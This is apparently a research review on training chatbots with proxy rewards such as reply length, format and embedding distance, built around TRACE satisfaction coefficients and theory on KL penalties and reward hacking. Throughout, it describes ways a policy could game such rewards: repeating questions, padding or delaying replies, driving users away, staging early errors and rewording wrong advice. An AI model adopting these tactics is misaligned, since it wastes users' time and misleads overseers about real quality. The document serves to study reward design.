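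*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, rewarding only task success, with no explicit penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, barely changed, while ordinary fine-tuning on fixed examples lowered them much more. They attribute this to the way reinforcement learning reweights texts the model already produces, and they prove that, in a simplified setting, it converges to the successful policy nearest the starting point.

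The two theories idealise training differently, and they can't both describe it exactly. But Shenfeld and colleagues' own toy experiment, which trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, leaves room for some drift. They computed the perfectly accurate answers that lay closest to the original model, and training directly on those preserved more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning came close to the nearest solution without quite reaching it. A policy trained on length without a penalty would probably keep most of its knowledge but lean further, on a given prompt, towards whichever long answer it already gave most often.

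Experiments with a penalty have also had mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with six penalty strengths and measured how varied its solutions remained. On one task, the strongest penalty (β = 0.3) kept diversity at 0.93, close to its starting value of 0.91, and the model solved 83 percent of problems within eight attempts. That is roughly what the theory predicts. On another task, the same penalty left diversity at 0.10 and the model solved only 21 percent of problems, compared with 82 percent for a method that replayed earlier solutions instead of penalizing distance.

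Developers may also stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often differ little in effect from stopping once the policy has moved a set KL distance. It also cites a finding that, at a given distance, a penalty yields more measured reward than early stopping but no more true reward. Stopping early limits how far the mix of forms can shift, so accuracy in the length example would end between 65 and 54 percent.

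Even an optimal policy could have little variety. The conference paper *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with equal rewards and a weak penalty, the optimal policy tends to concentrate on few outputs. This fits with its preserving the reference policy's ratios between equally rewarded outputs. If the reference policy gives a common misconception 50 times as often as the correct answer, in the same form, the optimal policy does too.

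### When content competes with form

In the length example, a false reply is no easier to produce than a true one, so the policy earns no extra reward by being inaccurate. It can earn more that way if accuracy uses up something that the rewarded quantity needs. For example, when the reward is for fast replies, checking a fact lowers it by delaying the reply.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person wants more of every attribute, but the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. If the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the agent would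 not yet have reached the optimum.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. A reward based only on advertising revenue and quality of engagement shifts resources towards those two. If the two attributes in each pair stay equal, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when the rewarded attributes are at about 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. Someone who saw only the early stages would conclude that the reward worked well.

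Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further. Under two additional conditions, optimizing any reward that leaves out an attribute eventually drives total value below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. If the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, as above, value is still lost, but only a limited amount. A chatbot's accuracy on one question also has a minimum, though the harm caused by a wrong answer may be unlimited.

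The theorem also assumes an agent that optimises without restraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent must leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged and the reward is suitable, every gain in the measured score is a real gain. A KL penalty limits changes in the probabilities of texts, which does not guarantee that the unmentioned attributes stay unchanged. In the length example, accuracy fell by 11 points even though the penalty was working as designed.

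A newer version drops the assumption of unrestrained optimisation. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that has a fixed budget of effort and still gives some weight to what its designer really wants. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should, and usually get less.

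Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent's priorities are half the designer's and half the evaluation's. If the evaluation measures only the first quality and gives it the same weight as the designer does, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50. The unmeasured quality drops by 37 percent and the total by about 5 percent. These losses are much smaller than the unlimited losses in the earlier theorem, and perhaps closer to what a developer would notice in practice.

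Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable and say that nobody in the field should be able to deny their axioms. But their model also assumes that effort spent on one quality doesn't improve another. Reading a question carefully might make a reply both more relevant, which an embedding distance can partly measure, and more accurate, which it can't. The theorem doesn't cover effort that improves both. How much of a chatbot's effort does this is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between structural signals.

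### When is a proxy hackable?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no two policies have this effect, raising the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

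Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can mix their actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. If a structural reward scores one form above another, it ranks a policy that always writes falsehoods in the first form above one that always writes truths in the second. Accuracy ranks these two policies in the opposite order. Every structural reward that isn't constant is therefore hackable, as long as the policy can write both true and false replies in both forms.

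Almost every practical reward is hackable in this sense, including those computed from the text. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The all-falsehoods policy exists, but training may never produce anything close to it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to apply. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that base policy. By this standard, length in the first example was never a proxy for accuracy, because the two were negatively correlated from the start. With a positive correlation, the first small step towards the optimum does raise accuracy, since its initial rate of change equals the covariance between reward and accuracy under the reference policy.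 Further steps may not. In this invented example, the reward is 0, 1 or 2 depending on length, and very long replies are rare and mostly wrong:

| Form | Reward | Accuracy | Share in reference | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 50% | 49% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 1 | 80% | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| Very long | 2 | 20% | 1% | 4% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | | | 65% | 70% | 35% |

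The correlation between reward and accuracy in the reference is 0.27, close to the 0.29 that Chen and colleagues obtained for their coding agent. Moderate training on this reward helps, but stronger training cuts accuracy roughly in half. The correlation is almost no help in predicting this drop, because it depends mainly on the short and medium replies that made up 99 percent of the data.

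## Which behaviours would the measured correlations reward?

Besides the random forest, Gooding and Grefenstette fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that can allow for some users rating more generously than others. Each structural feature has a coefficient, which is how many rating points predicted satisfaction changes by when the feature rises by one unit. They use these coefficients to diagnose what went right or wrong in finished conversations. For a policy in training, the same coefficients would determine how much reward it gained or lost by changing each feature.

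The list is approximate because the forest would compute the actual reward, and the reward it gives for any feature levels off near the most extreme values in the training conversations. But both models were trained on the same ratings, so changing a feature should usually move the reward in the same direction in both.

### Solving the task or ending the conversation

| Feature | Coefficient | Honest way to earn it | Empty way to earn it |
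|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | −0.076 per turn | Solve the task sooner | Get the user to give up |
| Highest similarity between two model replies | −5.0 for a rise from 0 to 1 | Offer new information | Reword the old information |
| Average duration of the model's turns | +0.018 per second | Work out a fuller answer | Pad the answer, or delay it |

The coefficients are in different units, so comparing their sizes can be misleading. Ending a conversation four turns early is worth 0.30 points, and making every reply last ten seconds longer is worth 0.18. Lowering the highest similarity from 0.9 to 0.7 is worth a full point, the same as cutting 13 turns, which is more than the average conversation contained. A policy can therefore gain the most on repetition, probably most easily by rewording.

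Ending a conversation early would also tend to lower its repetition score. Five replies make ten pairs to compare, while two make only one, so a short conversation has fewer chances to contain a very similar pair. A policy that drove users away would therefore tend to earn both rewards.

The duration of the model's turns is an agent-side signal, and a policy that controls its timing could increase it just by waiting. An experiment suggests that this might even please users. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people wrote slogans, weighed up job offers and did similar tasks with GPT-4o. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than the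 others did. Participants tended to attribute the delay to deliberation, although long waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt the system.

At the display speed in that experiment, ten extra seconds of text would be about 250 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. A policy could add 190 words of padding or delay the unpadded reply by ten seconds, and it would receive the same reward under that coefficient.

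People don't like delays in every setting. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that slower replies lowered engagement, perceived competence and willingness to talk to the agent again. People may expect an animated character in free conversation to answer faster than a text assistant asked for advice. A policy that learned to delay its replies in one setting could annoy people in the other.

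### Features whose names mislead

Some coefficients have surprising signs. The feature "model adherence to goal" is the average *distance* between the model's replies and the user's stated goal, so a higher value means less adherence. Its coefficient is positive in three of the six task categories: 5.7 in accessibility support, 6.0 in casual conversation and 6.5 in information seeking. Taken literally, users gave higher ratings when the replies were further from their stated goal, but Gooding and Grefenstette describe satisfaction in these categories as associated with goal adherence or goal-oriented responses.

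The table is probably right, and the description seems to be based on the feature's name instead of its definition. It's possible that the coefficient was calculated from a similarity and the printed definition is wrong, but the related features make that unlikely. The distances from the goal to the model's closest, furthest and final replies are unambiguously named as distances, and their coefficients in casual conversation are also positive (4.2, 4.3 and 3.9). If the average were a similarity, its coefficient should have had the opposite sign.

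"Semantic cohesion", the average similarity between a user's prompt and the conversation so far, has a similar problem. The paper's text says that cohesion raises satisfaction, but its table gives a coefficient of −3.04. Related features again support the table. The user's distance from the model's last reply has a positive coefficient in four categories. "User self-consistency", which despite its name measures the distance between one user prompt and the next, has a positive coefficient in two. These coefficients suggest that satisfied users moved on to something new, while dissatisfied users did not.

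Confounding most likely explains the signs of the user-side correlations. A bad reply causes both a low rating and a particular kind of next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes rephrasing the earlier request to get a better answer among its four kinds of negative feedback. A rephrased request is close to the original, so it lowers the user's distance and raises cohesion.

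Failure doesn't always produce a small step, though. Chen, Gul and colleagues note in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* that users may also respond to a bad reply by pivoting to another task. In the ChatGPT dialogues that Saito and colleagues studied, some dissatisfied messages stood out more when the detector also had the user's previous message. These messages were short, averaging 10.4 words, and differed more in style from the previous message than did dissatisfied messages that stood out with or without that context. In the TRACE data, rephrasing seems to have outweighed pivoting, but the sign of the correlation could easily reverse with another assistant and other users.

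The sign of the goal-distance correlation may have a more mundane cause. Suppose the stated goal is to get limescale out of a kettle. "I can help you get limescale out of your kettle" and "Sorry, I don't know how to get limescale out of your kettle" would both be very close to the goal. "Half fill it with vinegar, leave it for an hour and rinse twice" would probably be further away, because a useful answer contains things the user didn't already know. Replies that merely restate the goal would then score as the most faithful to it.

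Goal distance also overlaps with repetition. Two replies that each lie within 20 degrees of the goal can be at most 40 degrees apart, so their similarity is at least about 0.77. A model whose replies all stay that close to the goal will therefore score as repetitive. The positive coefficients for goal distance and the negative one for repetition may partly reflect the same failure.

Some of the weaker coefficients are probably due to chance. With at least 30 features and six categories, there were at least 180 possible linear effects, and about nine would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if no feature affected satisfaction. The goal convergence ratio in information seeking may be one of them. Its coefficient of −0.43 suggests that users disliked conversations that ended far from their closest approach to the goal, but its p-value is 0.041. The repetition effect is much less likely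 to be due to chance, with p-values below 0.001 in five categories.

The signs of these correlations would make odd incentives. A policy would receive more reward for staying far from the stated goal and for getting the user to change the subject. It could get the user to change the subject by answering the question so well that they didn't need to ask again, or by bringing up something more entertaining.

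### Pauses, recoveries and interactions

A straight line can't represent a feature that is best in moderation, so Gooding and Grefenstette also fitted generalised additive mixed models, which use flexible curves instead. Pauses are the clearest example. The median gap between turns had no significant linear effect in any category, but it had a significant curved effect in four of the six, as did the unevenness of the gaps. Users seem to have preferred pauses within a certain range. An agent could stay in that range by answering simple questions promptly and explaining any longer wait, or by using a timer to control when it sends every reply.

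The models also allow for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Gooding and Grefenstette ranked the candidate pairs by the size of that joint effect and discussed the top four:

| Pair of features | Where predicted satisfaction was lowest | What a policy could do |
|---|---|---|
| First reply's distance from the prompt; volatility | Close first reply, then large jumps | Keep later turns close together, whatever they say |
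| User's consistency; trend in model relevance | Consistent user, replies drifting away | Echo the user's latest wording |
| Median pause; volatility in the last turns | Long pauses and large late jumps | Speed up, or stick to one subject at the end |
| Cohesion; trend in model relevance | User on one subject, replies drifting away | Stay on that subject, right or wrong |

Gooding and Grefenstette call the conversations in the last row "coherently wrong". Both features measure only how well the two sides stay on the subject, so neither reflects whether the answers are correct. A confidently false conversation in which every reply stayed on the subject could have high cohesion and steady or improving relevance, which would put it well away from the low point and possibly near the peak. The models penalised drift, which may often have accompanied unhelpful answers in the conversations studied.

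This pair may also help explain the confusion over cohesion. Satisfaction was highest when high cohesion occurred with improving relevance. The negative coefficient of −3.04 is an average over all conversations, including the many in which a user stayed on one subject because the model kept failing. The text and the table could therefore both be correct, but about different conversations.

These surfaces need some caution. The 30 listed features make 435 pairs, and picking the largest few effects from so many tends to exaggerate their size. The largest effect, between a consistent user and worsening relevance, is 12.03. That can't be the size of a real difference in ratings, because ratings run from 1 to 5 and so can differ by at most four points. Either the surface extends into regions with few or no conversations, or the two features' separate effects cancel much of the 12.03. The pattern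 is still believable, since most people would be annoyed by replies that drift off topic while they patiently ask the same thing.

### Could a policy stage a bad start?

For the first pair in the table, predicted satisfaction peaked when a distant first reply came before a very stable conversation. Gooding and Grefenstette interpret this as pleasure in watching a system recover from an early error. If they are right, and a reward includes this effect, a policy might learn to make early errors on purpose.

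The coefficients for learning tasks suggest that a policy could raise its reward by adding a useless opening exchange, though nobody has tested this. In a conversation of four exchanges where each reply is at a distance of 0.2 from its prompt, the trend in relevance is flat. If the policy adds an opening exchange whose reply is at a distance of 0.5, the best-fitting line through the five distances falls by 0.06 per exchange. The coefficient for that trend is −8.25, so the change adds 0.50 points. The two extra turns subtract 0.17, so the policy gains about a third of a point even though the added exchange wastes the user's time.

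Adding up coefficients like this is crude because the features overlap. Some of the gain would disappear if the user repeated the question, since repeated prompts score badly in the same category. The policy would do better with a natural-seeming opening that led the user to add something new, such as a vague overview or an unnecessary question. Training could gradually push the policy towards such openings without anything that looked like deliberate sabotage.

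It is also doubtful that a distant first reply is usually an error, because a reply that adds a lot of information may lie far from a short prompt too. If so, many of the "recovery" conversations would have started with a substantial answer and stayed on it, and the bonus would partly reward good openings.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that models can learn detours of this kind. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained language models to answer a question, face an argument against their answer, and then answer again. They report that models trained on correctness alone increasingly discarded a correct answer and then recovered it, although the detour earned no extra reward.

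Their own reward gives a model little reason to fake a mistake. It gives 1 for a correct first answer and normally 1 for a correct final one. A correct final answer gets 2 if the first answer and the challenge were both wrong, so a model that recovers can score as much as one that was right throughout, but no more. This works because a program checks the first answer against a known solution. TRACE has only the first reply's distance from the prompt, which doesn't show whether the reply was a mistake.

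### Different tasks, different prices

The coefficients also vary by task. In the table below, a dash means that the linear model found no significant effect.

| Feature | Troubleshooting | Brainstorming | Casual conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | −0.109 | – | −0.087 |
| Highest similarity between two model replies | −6.40 | – | −6.16 |
| Duration of the model's turns, per second | +0.053 | +0.015 | +0.031 |
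| Model's average distance from the user's prompt | −4.31 | – | – |
| User's average distance from the model's last reply | – | – | +8.40 |
| Volatility | – | – | +7.36 |

In troubleshooting, users preferred replies close to what they had just asked. But the trend in distance from the original goal had a coefficient of +17.8, so they also preferred replies that moved away from that goal over time. Both preferences make sense if a good troubleshooter follows the problem from "my printer won't print" to a setting in a menu. However, a model could earn the same reward without helping, by repeating each question back with a few words added.

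In casual conversation, the incentive is almost the opposite. Larger jumps between turns went with higher ratings, both over the whole conversation and near its end. A policy could earn a high reward by picking up new subjects as they arise, as an interesting companion would, or by changing the subject at random. However, Gooding and Grefenstette infer from the effect of the model's closest reply in the non-linear results that a single very relevant reply can raise satisfaction with a conversation that otherwise wanders.

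Brainstorming gives a policy the least guidance. Only the duration of the model's turns had a significant linear effect, so a policy would mainly learn to take longer. The small sample can't fully explain this, since information seeking had even fewer conversations (142) but eleven significant linear effects. Some relationships in brainstorming were curved, including those for the distance between the user's consecutive prompts and the distance between the final turn and the goal. That makes sense for work in which people can wander too little or too far.

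A single reward for all of these tasks would have to detect the task from the structure or average over tasks that need different behaviour. With averaging, a policy might learn to wander, which suits casual conversation, even when a user needs help with a broken printer. Separate rewards would avoid this, but each would be based on a few hundred ratings at most. The largest category, learning, had only 646 conversations.

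### What embedding distance misses

Most of TRACE's features are distances, so they inherit the encoder's errors. Negation is the best-known weakness. With MPNet, a widely used encoder, the sentences "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" have a cosine similarity of 0.81, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. "There is no doubt that global warming is real" agrees with the first sentence, but its similarity to that sentence is only 0.78.

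Other encoders behave the same way. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. In a larger set of sentence pairs, encoders placed the partner sentence closer than the negation 77 percent of the time when the pair were near-equivalents, but only about half the time when people judged the pair roughly similar.

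Further training on negated and hedged sentences can help. After it, the MPNet encoder in the first example put the hoax sentence at 0.39 and the emphatic agreement at 0.85. But distance alone still has a geometric limit, which *MOLDCAST* (2026) explains for systems that search for contradictions. If closeness indicated contradiction, a contradicting passage would have to be close to both a statement and its paraphrase. The statement and the paraphrase would then be close to each other and wrongly count as contradicting. Treating texts that are far apart as contradicting would fail too, because unrelated texts are also far apart.

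Encoders do worse with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, where one answer gave a stake of 20 percent and the other 5 percent. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best result for any format was 74 percent, for numbers like 0.8, while results for four-digit whole numbers were at chance. The questions were synthetic and all about finance, but a reward that barely distinguishes 5 percent from 20 percent is unlikely to be much better with doses in milligrams.

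Distances are also poor at detecting invented facts. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of people with reference descriptions. Answers that showed real knowledge of the person had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference. Excluding refusals, answers that didn't show such knowledge still averaged 0.80. An invented biography of a computer scientist can be similar to the reference because it names the right field.

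A program that assesses meaning can do much better than one that compares embeddings on the same material. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set an embedding-based detector to catch about 95 percent of ChatGPT's factual errors in a benchmark, but it also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o-mini caught only 67 percent of the errors but flagged just 7 percent of the correct answers. At a threshold that caught the same 67 percent, the embedding detector would still have flagged about 78 percent of the correct answers. It had worked perfectly on artificial errors made by swapping in answers to other questions, which suggests that embeddings can detect mismatched answers much more reliably than factual errors in relevant ones.

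Combined with these blind spots, the repetition penalty can discourage clear corrections. If the model has recommended 50 milligrams of a medicine when the dose should be 5, the clearest correction repeats the sentence with the number changed. An encoder will probably give the two sentences nearly identical embeddings, so the penalty would treat the correction as repetition. The model would score better if it completely reworded the wrong advice.

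Frias measured this difference in the audit of software that checks rewritten instructions. In all 180 comparisons, restating an instruction faithfully in new words moved the embedding farther than reversing its meaning did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias attributes this mainly to shared words, since a reversal keeps most of them and a full restatement replaces nearly all. When word overlap was equal, the difference disappeared or reversed. A policy that writes its own replies would not be held to equal overlap, so it would be rewarded for using new words. The audited software approved all 56 changes that broke an instruction's meaning, and did worst on altered quantities and on "must" weakened to "should".

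A change in length alone can register as a change in topic. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then to longer extracts of up to 150. With the BGE encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With MPNet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. If the similarity between a model's replies rose with length as much as it did with BGE, the repetition coefficient of −5.0 would turn that 0.16 difference into 0.8 rating points. A policy could then get much of the reward for being less repetitive by writing shorter replies.

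*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that embeddings of long texts crowd together because the encoder has to compress several shifts of meaning into one list of numbers, so length may not be the direct cause. If so, repeating a sentence should matter less than adding sentences about other things. A developer could test for either effect before training by shortening, repeating and padding a sample of replies and measuring how much the reward changes. The results would apply only to that encoder, so changing it later could change which of these edits raise the reward.

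## What do models learn when trained on length, format or embedding movement?

Nobody seems to have trained a policy on TRACE, but researchers have trained models on the length and format of replies and on some of TRACE's ingredients, such as repetition and the distance between successive turns. These are all agent-side signals, so the reward doesn't require a user's reaction. Most of the models learned to do something they could already do, but more often. This sometimes made them noticeably better, but when there was an easy way to earn the reward without improving, the models often learned it.

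### Chatbots talking to themselves

A decade ago, chatbots trained on film subtitles were prone to dull answers and to loops, such as two bots endlessly telling each other "See you later". Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to fix this by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and rewarding each turn for moving on from the same bot's previous one. If h₁ and h₂ are the embeddings of a bot's two successive turns, the reward is

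−log cos(h₁, h₂)

where cos is their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.9 earns 0.11, a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.69, and a similarity of 0.1 earns 2.30. The reward grows fastest when the two turns are already almost unrelated, which encourages the bot to change the subject. Li and colleagues gave this term a quarter of the total weight. Another quarter rewarded turns that were unlikely to get a dull reply, and the remaining half rewarded turns that a language model found probable given the dialogue so far.

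After training, simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the model that training started from. This measure is close to what the training rewarded, since a conversation counted as over once a bot gave a dull reply or nearly repeated itself, so human judgements are better evidence. Judges preferred the trained bots' five-turn conversations in 72 percent of comparisons and the earlier model's in 12 percent. For single replies, they preferred the trained bots in 40 percent and the earlier model in 36 percent. The trained bots had mainly learned to keep a conversation going, often by ending a turn with a question. When asked its age, the earlier model answered "I'm 16", while the trained one added "why are you asking?" Li and colleagues don't report results for each reward separately, so the embedding term's contribution is unknown.

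The bots still failed in ways the formula makes likely. In one simulated dialogue they cycled through "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." Each bot's successive turns always differed, so the loop drew almost no penalty. TRACE's repetition feature would catch this loop because it compares every pair of replies. The bots also sometimes drifted to less relevant topics, which Li and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

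Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, trained separate bots on separate rewards, which makes the effects easier to tell apart. Their starting model was trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations, then practised by talking to a fixed copy of itself. Three of the five rewards were for form: asking questions, not reusing words from earlier turns, and staying close to the other speaker's turn in embedding space. The other two were for positive sentiment and low toxicity. For each reward, they trained one bot with a standard algorithm that adjusts the choice of each word, and another with their own algorithm, which also adjusts a representation of the whole reply. Crowdworkers chatted with the bots for at least three turns, continuing as long as they liked, and rated them from 1 to 7.

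| Reward | Algorithm | Quality | Diversity | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Word by word | 2.39 | 2.45 | 12.98 |
| Asking questions | Whole reply | 3.27 | 4.47 | 11.68 |
| Less repetition | Word by word | 2.74 | 4.28 | 11.52 |
| Less repetition | Whole reply | 3.00 | 4.41 | 10.66 |
| Similarity to the other speaker | Word by word | 2.71 | 3.86 | 12.36 |
| Similarity to the other speaker | Whole reply | 2.51 | 3.67 | 11.56 |

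The first bot in the table learned to ask a single question over and over, because the reward only checked for a question word and a question mark. Of all ten bots, it had the lowest quality rating and the longest chats, so a team that measured success by chat length would have chosen it. Training on the same reward with the other algorithm produced the bot with the highest quality rating. What a model learns from a structural reward can therefore depend heavily on the training algorithm.

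Combining all five rewards made this kind of exploitation harder but had little other effect. In a second study, the bot trained on the combined rewards with the whole-reply algorithm scored 2.91 for quality, compared with 2.84 for the starting model, and average chat length rose from 10.94 to 12.84.

A reward can also depend on the order of events in a dialogue. In *Unsupervised Dialog Structure Learning*, Shi, Zhao and Yu (2019) used 676 conversations about finding restaurants to estimate how likely each step is to follow another, such as presenting results after asking for a preference. At each turn, they penalized the policy by the KL divergence between these probabilities and its own. If the usual split between two next steps is 80 to 20, the penalty is 0.19 for a policy that splits them 50 to 50 and 0.83 for one that splits them 20 to 80.

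In simulations, this reward led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than a flat penalty of 1 per turn. But the policy also received 20 for completing the task and lost 10 for failing. The typical order alone couldn't have shown whether the restaurant was suitable, because "presenting results" is the same step either way. Shi and colleagues also built their simulated users from the same conversations, which probably made the typical order work unusually well.

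### Length as the only reward

By 2023, researchers had often noticed that RLHF makes replies longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of its benefit they could get by rewarding length alone. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on general questions, technical questions and helpful dialogue. The length reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|

where L was a target of 156, 250 or 120 tokens (short pieces of text), depending on the task. With a target of 156, a reply of 78 tokens earns 0.5, a reply of 156 earns 1, and anything longer earns less again. The table shows how often simulated judges preferred each method's replies to those of the starting model, so 50 percent means no improvement.

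| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight replies, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone produced three-quarters of the usual gain on general questions and slightly more than the usual gain on the other two tasks. The judges were language models, which may favour long replies, but that can't fully explain the gains. On general questions, the length-trained model won 56 percent of the time with replies averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight replies won only 48 percent of the time with an average of 141 tokens.

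Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its replies by being more descriptive. The results without the penalty support this for general questions and dialogue, but not for technical questions. In theory, training with a KL penalty shouldn't change the content of replies at a given length, but it is less clear whether it did. The two methods also produced different mixes of lengths, because the length target discourages very long replies, while picking the longest reply favors them.

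The results may reflect the learned reward models more than the merits of length. When replies of similar length were compared, only 2 percent of the reward increase from standard RLHF remained on general questions, compared with 27 percent on dialogue and 53 percent on technical questions. The preference data leaned only mildly towards length, with the longer reply preferred in 56 to 63 percent of pairs, but the reward models trained on them produced rewards that correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

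Balancing the data so that longer replies no longer won more often helped a lot on technical questions. The resulting policy wrote shorter replies than the starting model and beat standard RLHF 57 percent of the time. For dialogue, balancing only lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

Nobody seems to have repeated the length-only experiment with newer models and human judges.

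### Format and length in mathematics

Mathematics gives a firmer test because a program can check the answers. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on maths problems without telling them which answers were right. One reward was 1 if software could parse the answer as mathematics and 0 otherwise. A second version added a length reward that peaks at half the maximum length. A reply at a quarter of the maximum scores 0.75 for length, one at half scores 1, and one at the maximum scores −1. A badly formatted reply can't score above 0 for length.

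The scores below are averages over three sets of competition and school problems.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra maths training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

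For the Llama and Mathstral models, rewarding format alone produced roughly 60 and 45 percent of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and rewarding length as well raised this to 85 and 88 percent. The small Qwen model scored 3.8 points higher on average when rewarded for format and length than for correct answers, but that result is fragile. Two extra problems solved on AIME 2024 account for 2.2 of those points, because the test has only 30 problems and counts for a third of the average.

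These are large gains for rewards that never use the right answer. Another of their comparisons suggests that much of the gain came from better formatting. On a test called MATH500, format-only training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 87.3 to 96.3 percent, and the share of correct answers from 61.7 to 70.1 percent. If badly formatted answers always counted as wrong, the share of well-formatted answers that were correct rose only from 71 to 73 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 78 percent. As the KL theory predicts, the format reward mainly changed how often the model used the rewarded form.

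Xin and colleagues also conclude that the models gained no new knowledge. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the small Qwen model could solve 94.0 percent of MATH500 before any training. It solved 94.4 percent after training, whether on correct answers or on format and length. Training mostly made the first attempt more likely to succeed. The researchers expect little benefit for a model that can't already do the task.

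The shape of the length reward mattered a great deal. Xin and colleagues tried an earlier design in which reward rises steadily with length. Replies grew so quickly that by step 54, 52.9 percent were cut off at the length limit. Accuracy fell sharply, although the design also rewarded correct answers. Even with the reward that peaks halfway, the model sometimes filled space by repeating phrases or switching from one approach to another without finishing.

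Format may also explain some gains outside mathematics. On a test of predicting a program's output, the small Qwen model went from 27.5 to 57.6 percent after training on format and length, although it had practised only on maths. The model rewarded for correct answers fell to 20.9 percent. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of this kind of improvement is just answer format. It also reports that when the scoring program for Qwen2.5-Math can't extract a letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question, the program looks for one elsewhere in the text. Scoring rules like this can change a model's score even if its reasoning doesn't change.

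### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and gave the same small Qwen model rewards that had nothing to do with its replies. The first version of the paper lists the gains on MATH-500 from several rewards:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
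| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

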